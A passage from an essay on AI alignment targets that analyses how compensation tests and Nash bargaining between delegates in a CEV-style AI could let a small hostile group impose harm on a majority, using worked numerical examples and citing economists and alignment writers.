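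The other two moves, from Plantation to Small Orchard and from Small Orchard to Orchard, mirror the first two with the people and the fruits exchanged. All four changes passed both tests, yet Adam and Eve are back where they started. W. M. Gorman wrote about such cycles in 1955, and Lozada quotes him as suspecting that Scitovsky had never pictured anyone using the criterion routinely.

Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter requirement in 1950. One plan beats another only if, for every way of dividing the second plan's goods, some division of the first plan's goods would be better for everyone. This rules out cycles, because a plan cannot beat itself. It would block the move from Orchard to Small Plantation, since Adam would prefer all of Orchard's harvest and Eve would prefer all of Small Plantation's. But it would still allow the next move, which leaves Eve with 2 bananas out of a harvest of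 15 fruits. The requirement is consistent because it does not depend on how a plan actually divides the goods.

### Changes that pass although they waste goods or hurt everyone

Lozada found the same reversals even without money or prices. In his unfinished 2024 paper, a policy changes who holds one good, and people state its value to them in terms of another good. He also found that a change can pass Hicks's test even though it moves people away from a Pareto-optimal allocation, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

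He demonstrates this with a diagram, but an example can illustrate it too. Suppose Adam has 6 apples, while Eve has 1 apple and 6 bananas. No swap could help both of them. A proposed change takes 4 bananas from Eve and gives them to Adam, and people may make payments only in apples. Adam would want 2 apples to give up the change, but Eve has only 1, so she cannot buy him off and the change passes. Afterwards, both would gain if Adam swapped bananas for Eve's apple, so the change has created waste.

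This result depends on Eve compensating Adam only in apples. If she could offer both fruits, 1 apple and 2 bananas would satisfy Adam and leave her better off than under the change, so the change would fail.

Lozada (2021), an earlier and rougher draft, removes this restriction with definitions taken from the economist Takashi Hayashi. Under these definitions, compensation can involve any redistribution of all the available goods. This is closer to the original idea, but the results are hardly more reassuring. If the total of each good is fixed, every move to a Pareto-optimal allocation passes Hicks's test, and every move away from an allocation that is not Pareto-optimal passes Kaldor's. A move from a slightly wasteful allocation to one where Adam owns everything therefore passes both tests. The final allocation is Pareto-optimal because Adam can't be made better off and Eve can gain only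 at his expense.

When total output can grow, a change can pass Kaldor's test and leave everybody worse off. Suppose Adam has 10 apples and Eve has 10 bananas. A change raises the harvest to 11 of each but gives Adam all the bananas and Eve all the apples. Each now has fruit that they value at little more than half of what they had before. The change still passes, because redistributing the larger harvest could make both better off than they were at the start. The change would fail Hicks's test, which is an argument for requiring both tests.

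Applying a compensation test repeatedly can also have extreme results. In another diagram from the 2024 draft, two successive changes that pass Kaldor's test transfer everything one person owns to the other. With the same starting point and preferences, two changes that pass Hicks's test instead take almost everything from the person who gained under Kaldor's test. Who ends up with the goods depends on which test is used and who decides what to propose. These diagrams show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they would occur.

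### Paid and hypothetical compensation

Even a consistent test would face a dilemma about payment. In the irrigation example, suppose Eve actually gives Adam 4 bananas. He is as well off as before and she is better off, so a designer could approve the scheme and the payment together as a Pareto improvement, without a compensation test. But if Eve pays nothing, Adam has lost 2 apples, and it's hard to see why it should comfort him that she could have repaid him.

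*Harming Irreparably* (DeMartino, 2015) reports that the economist Amartya Sen made both points in 1979. Sen asked, "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?" The legal philosopher Jules Coleman similarly saw no reason to think that people would consent to a harmful policy because it might have been different.

Lozada applies the unpaid test to theft. Leaving aside the effect on incentives, a theft passes if the thief is rich enough that he could have paid the owner an acceptable price and still gained. The theft of the same object fails if the thief could not have afforded the price.

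Hicks was aware of the danger and wrote that reforms had usually gone through without compensation, so that economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He still did not think winners should always pay. He argued that people disagree about distribution, so no principle about payment could be generally acceptable. He recommended that economists consider every reform together with some scheme of compensation and count the costs of that scheme, since a tax to fund it may reduce production. He expected many small improvements to fail once these costs were included.

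This division of labour makes sense if somebody else can handle distribution, as Kaldor could leave Parliament to decide whether to compensate the landlords. If an AI's decision is final, there may be no parliament left to make the payment afterwards, so a designer who leaves compensation out of the rule has in effect decided against it. A powerful AI might also compensate people far more cheaply than a government can, which would weaken Hicks's practical reason for not always paying.

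For some losses, however, no payment would be enough. DeMartino points out that economists who use the test usually assume that every good has a substitute, so that enough money can make up for any harm. He asks whether even one father in a million would be indifferent between having his child and having the money offered for the child's death. If no sum would be enough for him, Kaldor's test, read literally, blocks the change however much everyone else would gain. An economist can avoid that result by entering a finite sum for the loss, but that misdescribes what the father wants.

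### Do gains and losses even out?

A more promising defence is that, over many decisions, someone who loses from one change may gain from the next ten, so everyone could end up better off under a policy of making every change that passes the test. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, whom DeMartino quotes, asks whether you would rather be born into a society that forbids every innovation that hurts anybody and stays at $3 a day, or one that allows innovation, perhaps with a safety net like Norway's, and reaches $137 a day.

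A long series of changes can leave almost everyone better off. Suppose each change either gives a person 2 units or takes 1 away, with equal probability. After one change, half of the people are worse off. After 100 independent changes, only about 1 person in 2,300 is worse off overall. If the policy would have this result, people have a good reason to accept it in advance, and Sen's objection loses most of its force.

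But the changes must be independent. If the same half of the population loses every time, it ends up much worse off after 100 changes than after the first. The losses must also be small. A. Mitchell Polinsky, who developed this defence in 1972, explicitly assumed that no loss or series of losses would "bankrupt" anyone and remove them from the game. DeMartino adds that the losses must be ones that can be made up for, unlike death or some violations of rights.

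He argues that actual economic policy has not met these conditions. In the United States, investors and people on high incomes gained from freer trade, and they also gained most from financial deregulation and tax reform. Many displaced workers never found jobs that paid as well. Lozada gives a similar reason for doubting that losses even out, and cites a model by Brad Hackinen in which repeated use of the test concentrates wealth, possibly until one lucky person owns almost everything. The model comes from an unpublished student thesis, so it carries limited weight, but the mechanism is plausible because people who win become richer and can offer more the next time.

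The defence is weakest when an AI makes one decision that settles the rest, such as which successor to build or who will control it, because people who lose cannot expect later decisions to make up for it. A designer could instead have the AI use the test for a long series of small decisions, which is closer to what Polinsky had in mind. In the worked case, though, the same 3 people would want the same 97 punished every time, so the losses would not be independent. Severe harm is also the kind of loss that Polinsky assumed would not occur.

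The economists had turned to compensation to avoid comparing one person's loss with another's gain. Defending a single decision as a good gamble for people who do not yet know which side they will be on requires that comparison. McCloskey's question about being born into a society is about such a gamble. To answer it for the worked case, a person would have to weigh the chance of being punished against the chance of enjoying the punishment.

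## When a compensation test lets a small group prevail

No published plan for an extrapolating AI seems to use the compensation test to combine people's preferences, so this section applies the economists' test to a case they never considered. The closest proposals involve real bargaining. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, for example, presents a hopeful picture of decentralised life alongside very capable AI. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can settle conflicts by paying one another as long as deals cost little to make. An AI that used the compensation test would work out from people's extrapolated preferences what the winners would pay and what the losers would need, then act on the comparison without anyone making a deal.

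A compensation test gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones, so a few people who badly want something can outweigh many who mildly object. This raises the question of how small a prevailing group can be, which one could call the minimal-group problem. It is unrelated to Henri Tajfel's "minimal group" experiments in psychology, in which people favoured members of their own group even when the groups were based on trivial differences.

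### What people pay with

The test needs a unit for measuring gains and losses, and money is a poor unit if the AI's decision changes what money can buy. Glick, Lozada and Bush, in a critique of how competition law uses the test, repeat an example from the economist E. J. Mishan. A consumer has $100. Halving all prices would let her buy the same things as doubling her income, but she would pay at most $50 for the lower prices and at most $100 for the higher income. If each policy costs $70, the test rejects the lower prices and approves the higher income.

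Suppose instead that people pay in shares of the resources that will exist once the AI is running, such as land, energy and computing power. These shares keep their meaning when prices change, and they let us ask what fraction of future resources someone would give up to get their way. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that an extra unit of resources is worth the same to a person however much they already have, though its worth may differ from person to person.

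### How many people it takes

Let N be the size of the population. A group of k people wants a change, and each of them would pay w to get it. Each of the other N − k people would need c to put up with it. The change passes Kaldor's test if

kw > (N − k)c.

Moving the terms in k to one side gives k(w + c) > Nc, so the group prevails if

k > Nc/(w + c).

Suppose that in a population of 1,000,000, each supporter would pay 100 units and each objector would need 0.01 units in compensation. The formula gives a threshold of 99.99, so 100 supporters are enough to prevail. Together they would pay 10,000 units, and the other 999,900 people would need only 9,999.

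The population's size doesn't affect the share of people required, which is c/(w + c), or about 1 in 10,000 here. Among 8 billion people, the same preferences would take about 800,000 supporters. That may sound reassuring, but it assumes that each supporter would pay the same amount however many people the change affects. Someone who wants to see heretics punished might pay more when there are more heretics to punish. If each supporter would pay v for every person harmed, the condition becomes

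kv(N − k) > (N − k)c, or simply k > c/v.

The number of people needed to prevail does not depend on the size of the population. With c at 0.01 and v at 0.001, 11 people can impose their demand on a town of 1,000 or on the whole world, as long as they have enough to pay with. Each of them would offer about 1 unit in the town, but about 8 million in a world of 8 billion, so in practice limits on what each person owns would matter a great deal.

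### The 3 against the 97

In the worked case, moving from Shared benefit to Demand lowers utility by 1.5 for each of the 97 people and raises it by 6 for each of the 3 hostile people. If a unit of resources is worth 1 utility to everyone, the 3 would give up at most 18 units in total for the change, but the 97 would need 145.5 in compensation, so the change fails the test. Demand would need 21 hostile people to pass, the same number as under the plain sum, because the test is equivalent to adding up utilities when resources are worth the same to everyone.

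Suppose that resources matter a tenth as much to the 3 as to everyone else. Their hatred is no stronger than before, but each would now give up 60 units to satisfy it. Together they would give up 180 units, so Demand passes.

In effect, the test divides each person's utilities by the value they place on a unit of resources, and so chooses the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. The 3 have a weight of 10, above the threshold of about 8.1 at which Demand overtakes Shared benefit. The change would pass whenever a unit was worth less than about an eighth as much to them as to the others.

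Poverty among the objectors has the same effect. Suppose the 3 are as they were at the start, but the 97 are so poor that a unit of resources is worth 10 utility to each of them. Each of the 97 would then accept 0.15 units as compensation for a loss of 1.5 utility. Together they would need only 14.55 units, and the 3 would pay 18.

A limit on payment can narrowly stop the 3. If each person can pay no more than their share of 40 units, the 3 can offer 120, which is too little. A fourth hostile person would bring the offer to 160, more than the 144 that the remaining 96 people would need.

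| Assumptions | The 3 would pay | The 97 would need | Does Demand pass? | Smallest group that gets Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit is worth 1 utility to everyone | 18 | 145.5 | No | 21 |
| A unit is worth 0.1 to each hostile person | 180 | 145.5 | Yes | 3 |
| A unit is worth 10 to each of the others | 18 | 14.55 | Yes | 3 |
| A unit is worth 0.1 to each hostile person, and nobody can pay more than 40 | 120 | 145.5 | No | 4 |

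### Wealth, and having enough

The test's bias towards the rich is an old complaint. Glick and colleagues discuss a case from the legal scholar Richard Posner, in which a poor family and a wealthy dilettante both want the same pituitary extract. The family's child will be a dwarf without it, while the dilettante wants it to grow a giant gerbil. Under the test, the dilettante gets the extract because he would pay more for it.

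Asking the losers what they would accept probably doesn't avoid this, even though their bank balances don't limit the amount. Glick and colleagues point out that a poor person would probably still accept less than a billionaire to have his home polluted, because the money would do more for him. The third row of the table is an extreme version of this.

Indifference to resources is a separate worry, because it would give people more influence even if everyone owned the same amount. A hermit with few material wants would have more influence than someone who hopes to build a hospital with her share. Someone who cares only about punishing heretics would have more influence than either. A person with generous plans for her resources values each unit more, so she would bid less for anything else.

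The problem gets worse if people can reach a point where more resources are of no use to them. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay about how a vast expansion of resources could bring people's goals into line, notes that some desires are satiable and treats this as a reason for optimism, because people who already have plenty gain little by grabbing more. Under a compensation test, however, satiation can help a small group prevail. Suppose each of the 3 hostile people owns 60 units but has no use for more than 10. Each would give up the other 50 for any benefit, however small, so they would pay 150 in total, and Demand would pass even if it gave each of them only 0.1 utility instead of 6. Their payments would then depend on how much they have to spare and hardly at all on how strongly they want Demand.

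If everybody had all the resources they wanted, Kaldor's test would block any change that hurt anyone even slightly, because no extra resources could make up for the loss. Hicks's test would allow a change that pleased one person a little and ruined everyone else, because no offer of resources could persuade that person to give it up. An AI using either test might come closer to these extremes as people became richer.

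### Whichever outcome comes first

In the last row of the table, Kaldor's test keeps whichever outcome is already in place. The 3 can offer only 120 units for a move from Shared benefit to Demand, which is too little to compensate the 97. If Demand is already in place, the 97 would pay 145.5 units to return to Shared benefit, but the 3 would need 180, or 60 each, to give Demand up.

The asymmetry arises because a person's holdings limit what they can pay but not what they can ask for. When the 3 want Demand, they can offer no more than 40 units each; when they already have it, they can ask for 60. Glick and colleagues give a similar example of a polluting factory worth $14 to its owners. Its neighbours would need $20 to put up with it but would pay only $10 to keep it out. Kaldor's test therefore rejects a new factory but lets an existing one stay. Hicks's test approves a new factory and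 then its removal.

Hicks's test also cycles in the worked case. The 97 can't offer the 3 enough compensation to give up a move to Demand, so that move passes. The 3 can't offer the 97 enough to give up the move back, so that passes too.

An AI would presumably start from Nothing, but where it ends up depends on which change it considers first. The move from Nothing to Shared benefit passes because nobody loses. The move from Nothing to Demand also passes, since the 3 would pay 120 and the 97, who lose only 0.5 each, would need 48.5. Both moves pass Hicks's test too. The AI therefore stays at whichever of the two outcomes it considers first, even if its designers require every change to pass both tests. Comparing all four outcomes at once would not decide between Shared benefit and Demand either, because neither beats the other. The 3 could then prevail without allies if they had some influence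 over the order in which the AI considers changes.

The economist Robert Willig argued in 1976 that what people would pay for a change and what they would accept as compensation are usually close. His approximation implies that the gap grows with the size of the change relative to the person's income. If a change is worth 1% of someone's income and their spending on the good rises in step with income, the gap is only about 1% of the change's value. But Glick and colleagues point to an entry in Willig's table where the change is worth 15% of income, spending on the good rises five times as fast as income, and the gap is about 98% of the change's value. So the starting point may hardly matter when an AI decides where to put a bus stop, but it may matter a lot when the AI decides who gets what share of the future, because that decision is about as large as any can be relative to what people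 own.

### An objector with no price

So far, some sum of money could compensate every objector. A single objector whom no sum could compensate, like the father whose child died, can block a change that would greatly benefit the other 99.

*Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils of Potential Pareto* (Lozada, 2022) distinguishes an infinite price from a finite price that exceeds everything there is. Severe harm has the second kind of price. If each of the 100 people owns 40 units, and a unit is worth 1 utility to each of the 97, then the 97 would need 9,797 units to accept Severe harm in place of Shared benefit, but only 4,000 exist. The 97 are therefore safe from Severe harm even if the 3 would give up everything they own.

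A person can have an infinite price for a loss, meaning that no amount of resources would compensate them, without being a fanatic or having an infinitely strong preference. Suppose extra resources could never be worth more than 50 utility to someone, however much they received. Then no payment could make up for a loss of 100 utility. If people already had so much that more resources wouldn't benefit them at all, nothing could compensate them for even the smallest loss.

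This veto protects potential victims, but the test gives it to everyone else as well. The 3 hostile people in the worked case don't mind Shared benefit, but if no payment would get one of them to accept an AI helping the 97 at all, Shared benefit would fail too. Extrapolation might remove some vetoes, since people sometimes refuse to name a price only because the question offends them. But among 8 billion people, there would probably still be somebody who objected to almost any given thing an AI might do and would refuse any payment to accept it.

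Under Hicks's test, a supporter who would accept no compensation has even more power. If one person wouldn't give up Severe harm for anything, the 99 others could never offer enough to stop it, and it would pass with a single supporter. Requiring both tests prevents this but still leaves every objector with a veto.

### Why strong preferences should sometimes win

Never letting a few people prevail over many would rule out a lot of good decisions. Suppose the 3 are amateur astronomers who want one valley left unlit at night. This is worth 6 utility to each of them, and each of the other 97 people loses 0.1 because they must drive home more carefully. If resources are worth the same to everyone, the astronomers would give up 18 units to keep the valley dark, and the others would need 9.7 in compensation. The valley therefore stays dark under the test, even though a majority vote would light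 it by 97 to 3.

The test can also help large groups whose members each care a little. Suppose that restoring a coral reef would take 60 units of resources, and that each of the 100 people would contribute 1 unit. Nobody would restore it alone, but together they would contribute 100. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that trades of this sort, in which people shift some resources from things only they want to things many people value, could matter a lot for whether the future goes well. The essay notes that people must have goals of both kinds, because they would have no need to trade if they all wanted the same things and nothing to fund jointly if they shared no goals. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought also considers a very good future more likely to come from partial agreement combined with trade or compromise than from full agreement.

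A defender of the test might go further and say that its verdict on Demand is right too. In a variant of the case, the 3 are monks who want to ring a loud bell at dawn. The bell would annoy each of the 97 slightly, and the monks would give up most of what they own to ring it. If they paid everyone for the annoyance, few people would call the result unjust. The numbers could be the same as in the second row of the table, so anyone who approves of the bell and rejects Demand must be objecting either to what the 3 want or to the fact that they don't pay. The test can't take account of what they want, because its only inputs are w and c. A designer who thinks that what people want matters would have to exclude hostile preferences before applying the test.

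### Equal shares, caps and actual payment

Giving everybody the same share of resources would solve Posner's problem, because no one could outbid a poor family merely by being rich. It would also limit how small a prevailing group could be. Suppose everyone's share is e, and each objector would need a fraction f of a share, so that c = fe. Nobody can pay more than e, so even people willing to give up everything they own must make up more than

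f/(1 + f)

of the population. If the harm to each objector is equivalent to 1% of a share, slightly under 1% of people can impose it. If it is equivalent to half a share, the group needs a third of the population, and if it is equivalent to a whole share, it needs a majority. In the worked case with shares of 40, Demand takes 4 people and Severe harm takes 72.

So equal shares protect people well from serious harms but poorly from minor ones. This protection also depends on how the AI counts people. If one of the three made a copy of himself and the copy received its own 40 units, the four could pay 160 and Demand would pass, whereas the hostile group needed 22 copies under the plain sum. The AI could prevent this by making copies split the original person's share.

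A designer could also cap each person's offer at less than they own. If nobody may offer more than 6 units for any one change, Demand again takes 21 people, however little they value resources. A cap of 1.5 units raises the number to 51, but then the astronomers could together offer only 4.5 units for their dark valley and would lose it. Any cap low enough to stop a small group from imposing a mild harm will also stop a small group from protecting something it loves when that burdens others to a similar degree.

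Capping the compensation people may ask for would stop someone whom no amount would satisfy from vetoing an outcome. But if requests and offers are both capped at 40 units, and a conflict is so severe that everyone reaches the cap, then everyone counts equally and the test becomes a majority vote. With 97 hostile people and 3 targets, the targets would lose.

Making the winners actually pay changes more than either of these repairs. If the AI only checks whether the 3 could pay, they keep their resources and could use them to back one demand after another. Suppose they own 60 units each and would give up all of them. If they had to pay for Demand, they would hand over 145.5 of their 180 units and couldn't afford to do it again. The 97 would also be as well off by their own standards as under Shared benefit.

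Real payment would also expose the false gains that Boadway found when a change alters prices. Glick and colleagues give a numerical example, adapted from a textbook. Two people share 156 apples and 100 bananas. At the new prices, the winner could pay up to $96.48 and the loser would need only $80.29. But at those prices, leaving both people as well off as they were at the start would take 196 apples, 40 more than they have. Shares of future resources could hide the same mistake, because land, energy and computing power are not interchangeable.

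AI agents may also make payment easier to arrange. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on these agents, predicts that they will greatly reduce transaction costs by searching, negotiating and completing deals on people's behalf.

Payment doesn't remove the influence of wealth, however. Pivato objects that money favours the rich in schemes with actual compensation as well as hypothetical ones. A poor person may still consent in return for a small payment. Payment also doesn't help with someone who would refuse any sum. If the AI must fully compensate everyone, that person can stop anything, and if it may leave someone out, a small group can again impose a loss on others without paying for it.

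It also replaces a calculation with a negotiation. The neighbours in the factory example needed $20 to accept the factory but would pay only $10 to keep it out, so their bargaining position depends on whether the factory gets built if the negotiation fails.

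## Bargaining between delegates and the choice of fallback

An AI could also settle disagreements by working out how a negotiation would end if every person had a delegate in it. Like the factory's neighbours, each delegate would compare an offer with what would happen if the talks failed. In Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV), the assumed fallback comes from a proposal about how one person should make moral decisions.

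### From one person's doubts to a parliament of humanity

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes an imaginary parliament for deciding what to do when you don't know which moral theory is correct, an idea Bostrom worked on with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose someone gives egoism a 90% chance of being right and total utilitarianism 10%. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on other issues to win on the one they care about most. The person might then live selfishly except for donating part of their income to research on existential risks.

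In an ordinary parliament, a bloc with 51% of the votes has no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore proposed making the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. He called the model a kind of metaphor and admitted that it was a bit under-determined.

Arbital applies the parliamentary model to CEV, with delegates representing people instead of theories. Vegans' delegates could then use their limited influence to protect animals. Arbital considers it fair that this protection uses up some of their influence. Someone might object that vegans shouldn't have to give up anything to prevent cruelty, but Arbital replies that the programmers have no particular reason to listen to this person rather than to anybody else.

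Newberry and Ord gave the first detailed account of the parliament in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Their main example is Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. The other 60% is split among three views that oppose the pie, and one of these, with 10%, also strongly opposes the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry. Many would prefer another dish, but none strongly objects to the curry, and the delegates who object to pork or clams will bargain hard to keep those dishes out of the lottery.

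Newberry and Ord argue that this protects minorities without letting extreme theories take over. A theory on which every decision is vitally important gains no extra influence overall, because its number of delegates is fixed. Newberry and Ord also reject the name "random dictator" for their lottery, since delegates can bargain first and vote for a compromise. But if the delegates find no compromise, each votes for their own favourite and the lottery picks one of these favourites, so the fallback is still a random dictator.

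The arrangement also requires the delegates to be wrong about how the votes will be counted. Newberry and Ord point out that one can stipulate this in an imaginary parliament. The mistake is harder to justify in CEV, which is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

### How the people who want the worst harm gain the most

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* starts from favourable assumptions. Every delegate represents their person perfectly, so mistakes in extrapolation can't be to blame for the result. A tiny number of fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves to suffer as much as possible. The argument then runs as follows:

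1. The fanatics' delegates think that even a few votes for the maximum punishment give it some chance of happening. Without a deal, they will vote for it.
2. The heretics' delegates believe the same thing about the lottery, so they want to prevent those votes.
3. The fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.
4. The heretics would accept the lesser punishment, as long as the small chance of the maximum one seems even worse to them.
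5. Nearly everybody therefore votes for the lesser punishment, and it wins the real count.

The heretics thus accept a real punishment to avoid a lottery that was never going to take place.

A reviewer of the post wished it had also included a smaller example, and thought the same problem could arise with five people, cake and spanking if one of the five was sadistic. Suppose four people want everyone to have cake, which each of them rates at 1, and the fifth wants to see the four spanked, which each of the four rates at −10. If one of the five is chosen at random to decide, the expected value for each of the four is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. The four would be better off agreeing to be slapped, which each of them rates at −1. If the fifth person prefers a guaranteed slap to a one-in-five chance of a spanking, all five vote for the slap.

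According to Cederborg, the lesser punishment can be arbitrarily bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg adds that someone who wants to inflict a minor harm can demand only a minor concession for giving it up. If several hostile groups take part, the one that wants the worst harm gets the biggest advantage. Bostrom's original parliament has the same flaw, but a moral theory that demands the suffering of another theory would be very unusual. Cederborg proposes restricting which preferences about a person the AI takes into account.

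### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky's concession, in his 2023 note on Arbital, includes numbers that show when the fallback becomes worse than nothing. Heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary person, nothing is worth 0, and Hell is worth -100. He says that such people's utilities have "negative skew", because an enemy can hurt them far more with a given amount of resources than a friend can help them. If a fraction p of the population wants Hell for the rest, an ordinary person values the random-dictator fallback at

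(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−100) = 1 − 101p.

The fallback's value is negative if p is above 1/101, or about 0.99%. The 1% in Yudkowsky's example is just above this threshold, so the fallback is worth -0.01. If Hell is h times as bad as Heaven is good, the threshold is 1/(h + 1).

Above the threshold, ordinary people would rather let the hostile group use all the resources harmlessly than risk the lottery, so the group can take the entire future. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

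The threshold measures how much the others would concede if they had to, which may be more than the hostile group would get. The hostile group also prefers a deal to the lottery, because the lottery would probably leave them with nothing.

In the worked case, a random dictator would choose Shared benefit 97% of the time and Severe harm 3% of the time. This fallback is worth 0.97 − 3 = −2.03 to each of the 97 and 0.3 to each of the 3. Both groups would prefer Demand, which is worth −0.5 to each of the 97 and 6 to each of the 3. The 3 would refuse Shared benefit because it is worth 0 to them, less than the fallback. Demand is the only one of the four outcomes that everybody prefers to the fallback, so the delegates would choose it if they had to agree on one outcome for certain. With 2 hostile people, the others would still accept Demand, since the fallback would be worth −1.02 to each of them.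 With only 1 hostile person, the fallback would be worth −0.01 to each of the others, and they would refuse Demand.

The delegates would probably have more flexibility than that. For example, they could agree to build a successor AI that draws lots between Shared benefit and Demand. The 3 would accept any lottery that gave Demand more than a 5% chance, and the 97 would accept even a 100% chance. We need a theory of bargaining to predict where in that range the delegates would settle.

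### The Nash bargaining solution

Neither the CEV proposal nor Newberry and Ord's account fixes one formula for how delegates bargain. The standard formula comes from the mathematician John Nash. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. If uᵢ is person i's utility from a proposed deal and dᵢ is their utility from the fallback, the Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product

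(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ),

among deals that leave nobody worse off than the fallback.

Suppose two people can share 10 coins if they agree and get nothing otherwise. They choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. An even split is best, because 5 × 5 = 25, while 6 and 4 gives only 24. If the first person will get 4 coins even without a deal, this better fallback gives them a larger share. The best split is then 7 and 3, which leaves each person 3 coins above their fallback.

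The formula doesn't require utilities to be normalised. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, every product becomes ten times as large, so the same deal still wins. The hostile people can't gain influence by having their preferences written in bigger numbers, as they could under the plain sum.

Now let x be the probability of Demand in a lottery between Demand and Shared benefit. Each of the 97 gets 1 − 1.5x, which is 3.03 − 1.5x more than the fallback. Each of the 3 gets 6x, which is 6x − 0.3 more. The Nash solution maximises

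(3.03 − 1.5x)⁹⁷ × (6x − 0.3)³.

At the maximum, a slight increase in x lowers the first factor by the same percentage as it raises the second:

145.5/(3.03 − 1.5x) = 18/(6x − 0.3).

This gives x ≈ 0.109. Allowing lotteries that include Nothing or Severe harm wouldn't change the result.

So 3% of the population gets about an 11% chance of Demand. That is much more than their share of the votes, but far less than control of the entire future. On average, each of the 97 still gets 0.84, compared with 1 under Shared benefit. But an AI that decides only once will either help the 97 or, with a probability of about one in nine, punish them.

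Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have a related objection to the Nash solution. Many people who are unsure whether to give to a poverty charity or an animal charity are inclined to split the money. The Nash solution can recommend a split, but it ranks a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one charity just as highly, and most of these people don't want that.

Cederborg's warning about worse harms still holds. If each of the 97 rated Severe harm at -1,585 instead of -100, and nothing else changed, the 3 would be certain to get Demand under the Nash solution.

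A very small group needs Severe harm to be much more extreme. If a hostile fraction p has the same preferences as the 3, the others will prefer Demand to the fallback once Severe harm is about 1.5/p times as bad as Shared benefit is good. The Nash solution gives the group Demand for certain only once Severe harm is about 1.5/p² times as bad. For one person among 8 billion, these ratios are 12 billion and about 10²⁰. Cederborg's case of 10¹⁵ minds tormented for 10¹⁵ years would exceed both if people's horror grew in proportion to the number of victims and the years of suffering.

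Much depends on whether there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be for a person. If nothing could be more than 1,000 times as bad for a person as Shared benefit is good, a group smaller than 1 in 1,001 couldn't make the fallback worse than nothing, so a lone fanatic would get very little. But it would be reckless to rely on such a limit, because a person who cares about others may well think that a billion victims are far worse than a thousand.

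### Individuals or blocs

Everything so far assumes that 100 individuals bargain. If the 97 and the 3 instead bargain as two blocs of equal standing, the Nash solution maximises (3.03 − 1.5x)(6x − 0.3). This product rises all the way to x = 1, so the 3 get Demand for certain.

A designer might combine people into blocs to save computing time, or because their preferences are very similar. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the formula in which this doesn't change the result, because each party's gain is raised to a power equal to that party's weight. With a weight of 0.97 for one bloc and 0.03 for the other, x is again 0.109. Splitting a bloc in two also makes no difference, because a gain raised to the power 0.01 times the same gain raised to the power 0.02 equals that gain raised to the power 0.03.

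The weights need to be based on the number of people, though, and any copies a person made of himself would have to share his weight.

### One vote or many

The size of the decision also matters. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be true. She must kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to preventing human extinction or to helping homeless people. Under the first theory, preventing extinction matters a great deal, and killing the one person is slightly better than letting two die. Under the second, not killing matters a great deal, and helping the homeless is the slightly better use of the money.

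If the delegates bargain over each choice separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each one, and each theory gets 0 on average on a scale from -10 to 10. If they bargain over both choices together, each delegate can give way on the issue that matters less to its theory. Jenny then doesn't kill anyone and gives the money to preventing extinction, and each theory gets 9.

This is a good reason for people's delegates to bargain over everything at once. Another is that separate votes can give the AI circular preferences, as majority voting can. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* therefore uses the version with a single vote, in which delegates decide what successor AI to build. But with a single vote, one fallback decides everything if the delegates don't agree. A hostile delegate has far more bargaining power when they might get to design the successor AI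 than when they might only become dictator over a bus route.

### Random dictators, worst cases and doing nothing

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there may be a strike, and both sides can estimate what they would lose. Bargaining between delegates inside an AI is only a metaphor, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note about bargaining between moral theories, so somebody must choose the fallback for when the delegates fail to agree. The two philosophers suggest three main candidates: a random dictator, each party's worst available outcome, and a fallback set from outside, such as doing nothing. The choice makes a large difference in the worked case.

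| Fallback | Worth to each of the 97 | Worth to each of the 3 | Chance of Demand if 100 individuals bargain | Chance of Demand if two equal blocs bargain | Smallest group that gets Demand for certain, if individuals bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 | None while anyone objects |
| Random dictator | -2.03 | 0.3 | 0.109 | 1 | 12 |
| Random dictator, with Severe harm off the list | 0.955 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 | None while anyone objects |
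| Each person's worst outcome | -100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second and third rows show that the 3 get their extra leverage from the option of Severe harm. If nobody could choose it, a random dictator would pick Demand 3% of the time, and the delegates could not improve on that for both groups. Allowing it raises the chance of Demand from 3% to about 11%, although the agreed lottery never includes Severe harm.

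The result in the last row arises because the 97 have much more to lose from the fallback, even though it treats everyone equally harshly. Compared with Severe harm, Shared benefit is worth 101 to each of the 97 and Demand is worth 99.5, only 1.5% less. For the 3, switching from Shared benefit to Demand raises the gain from 0 to 6.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a general condition for this to happen. Suppose the majority favours option A, the minority favours option B, and the two sides can agree on any lottery between them. The minority gets B for certain if

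minority's weight / majority's weight > (majority's loss from B instead of A / majority's gain from B over the fallback) × (minority's gain from B over the fallback / minority's gain from B over A).

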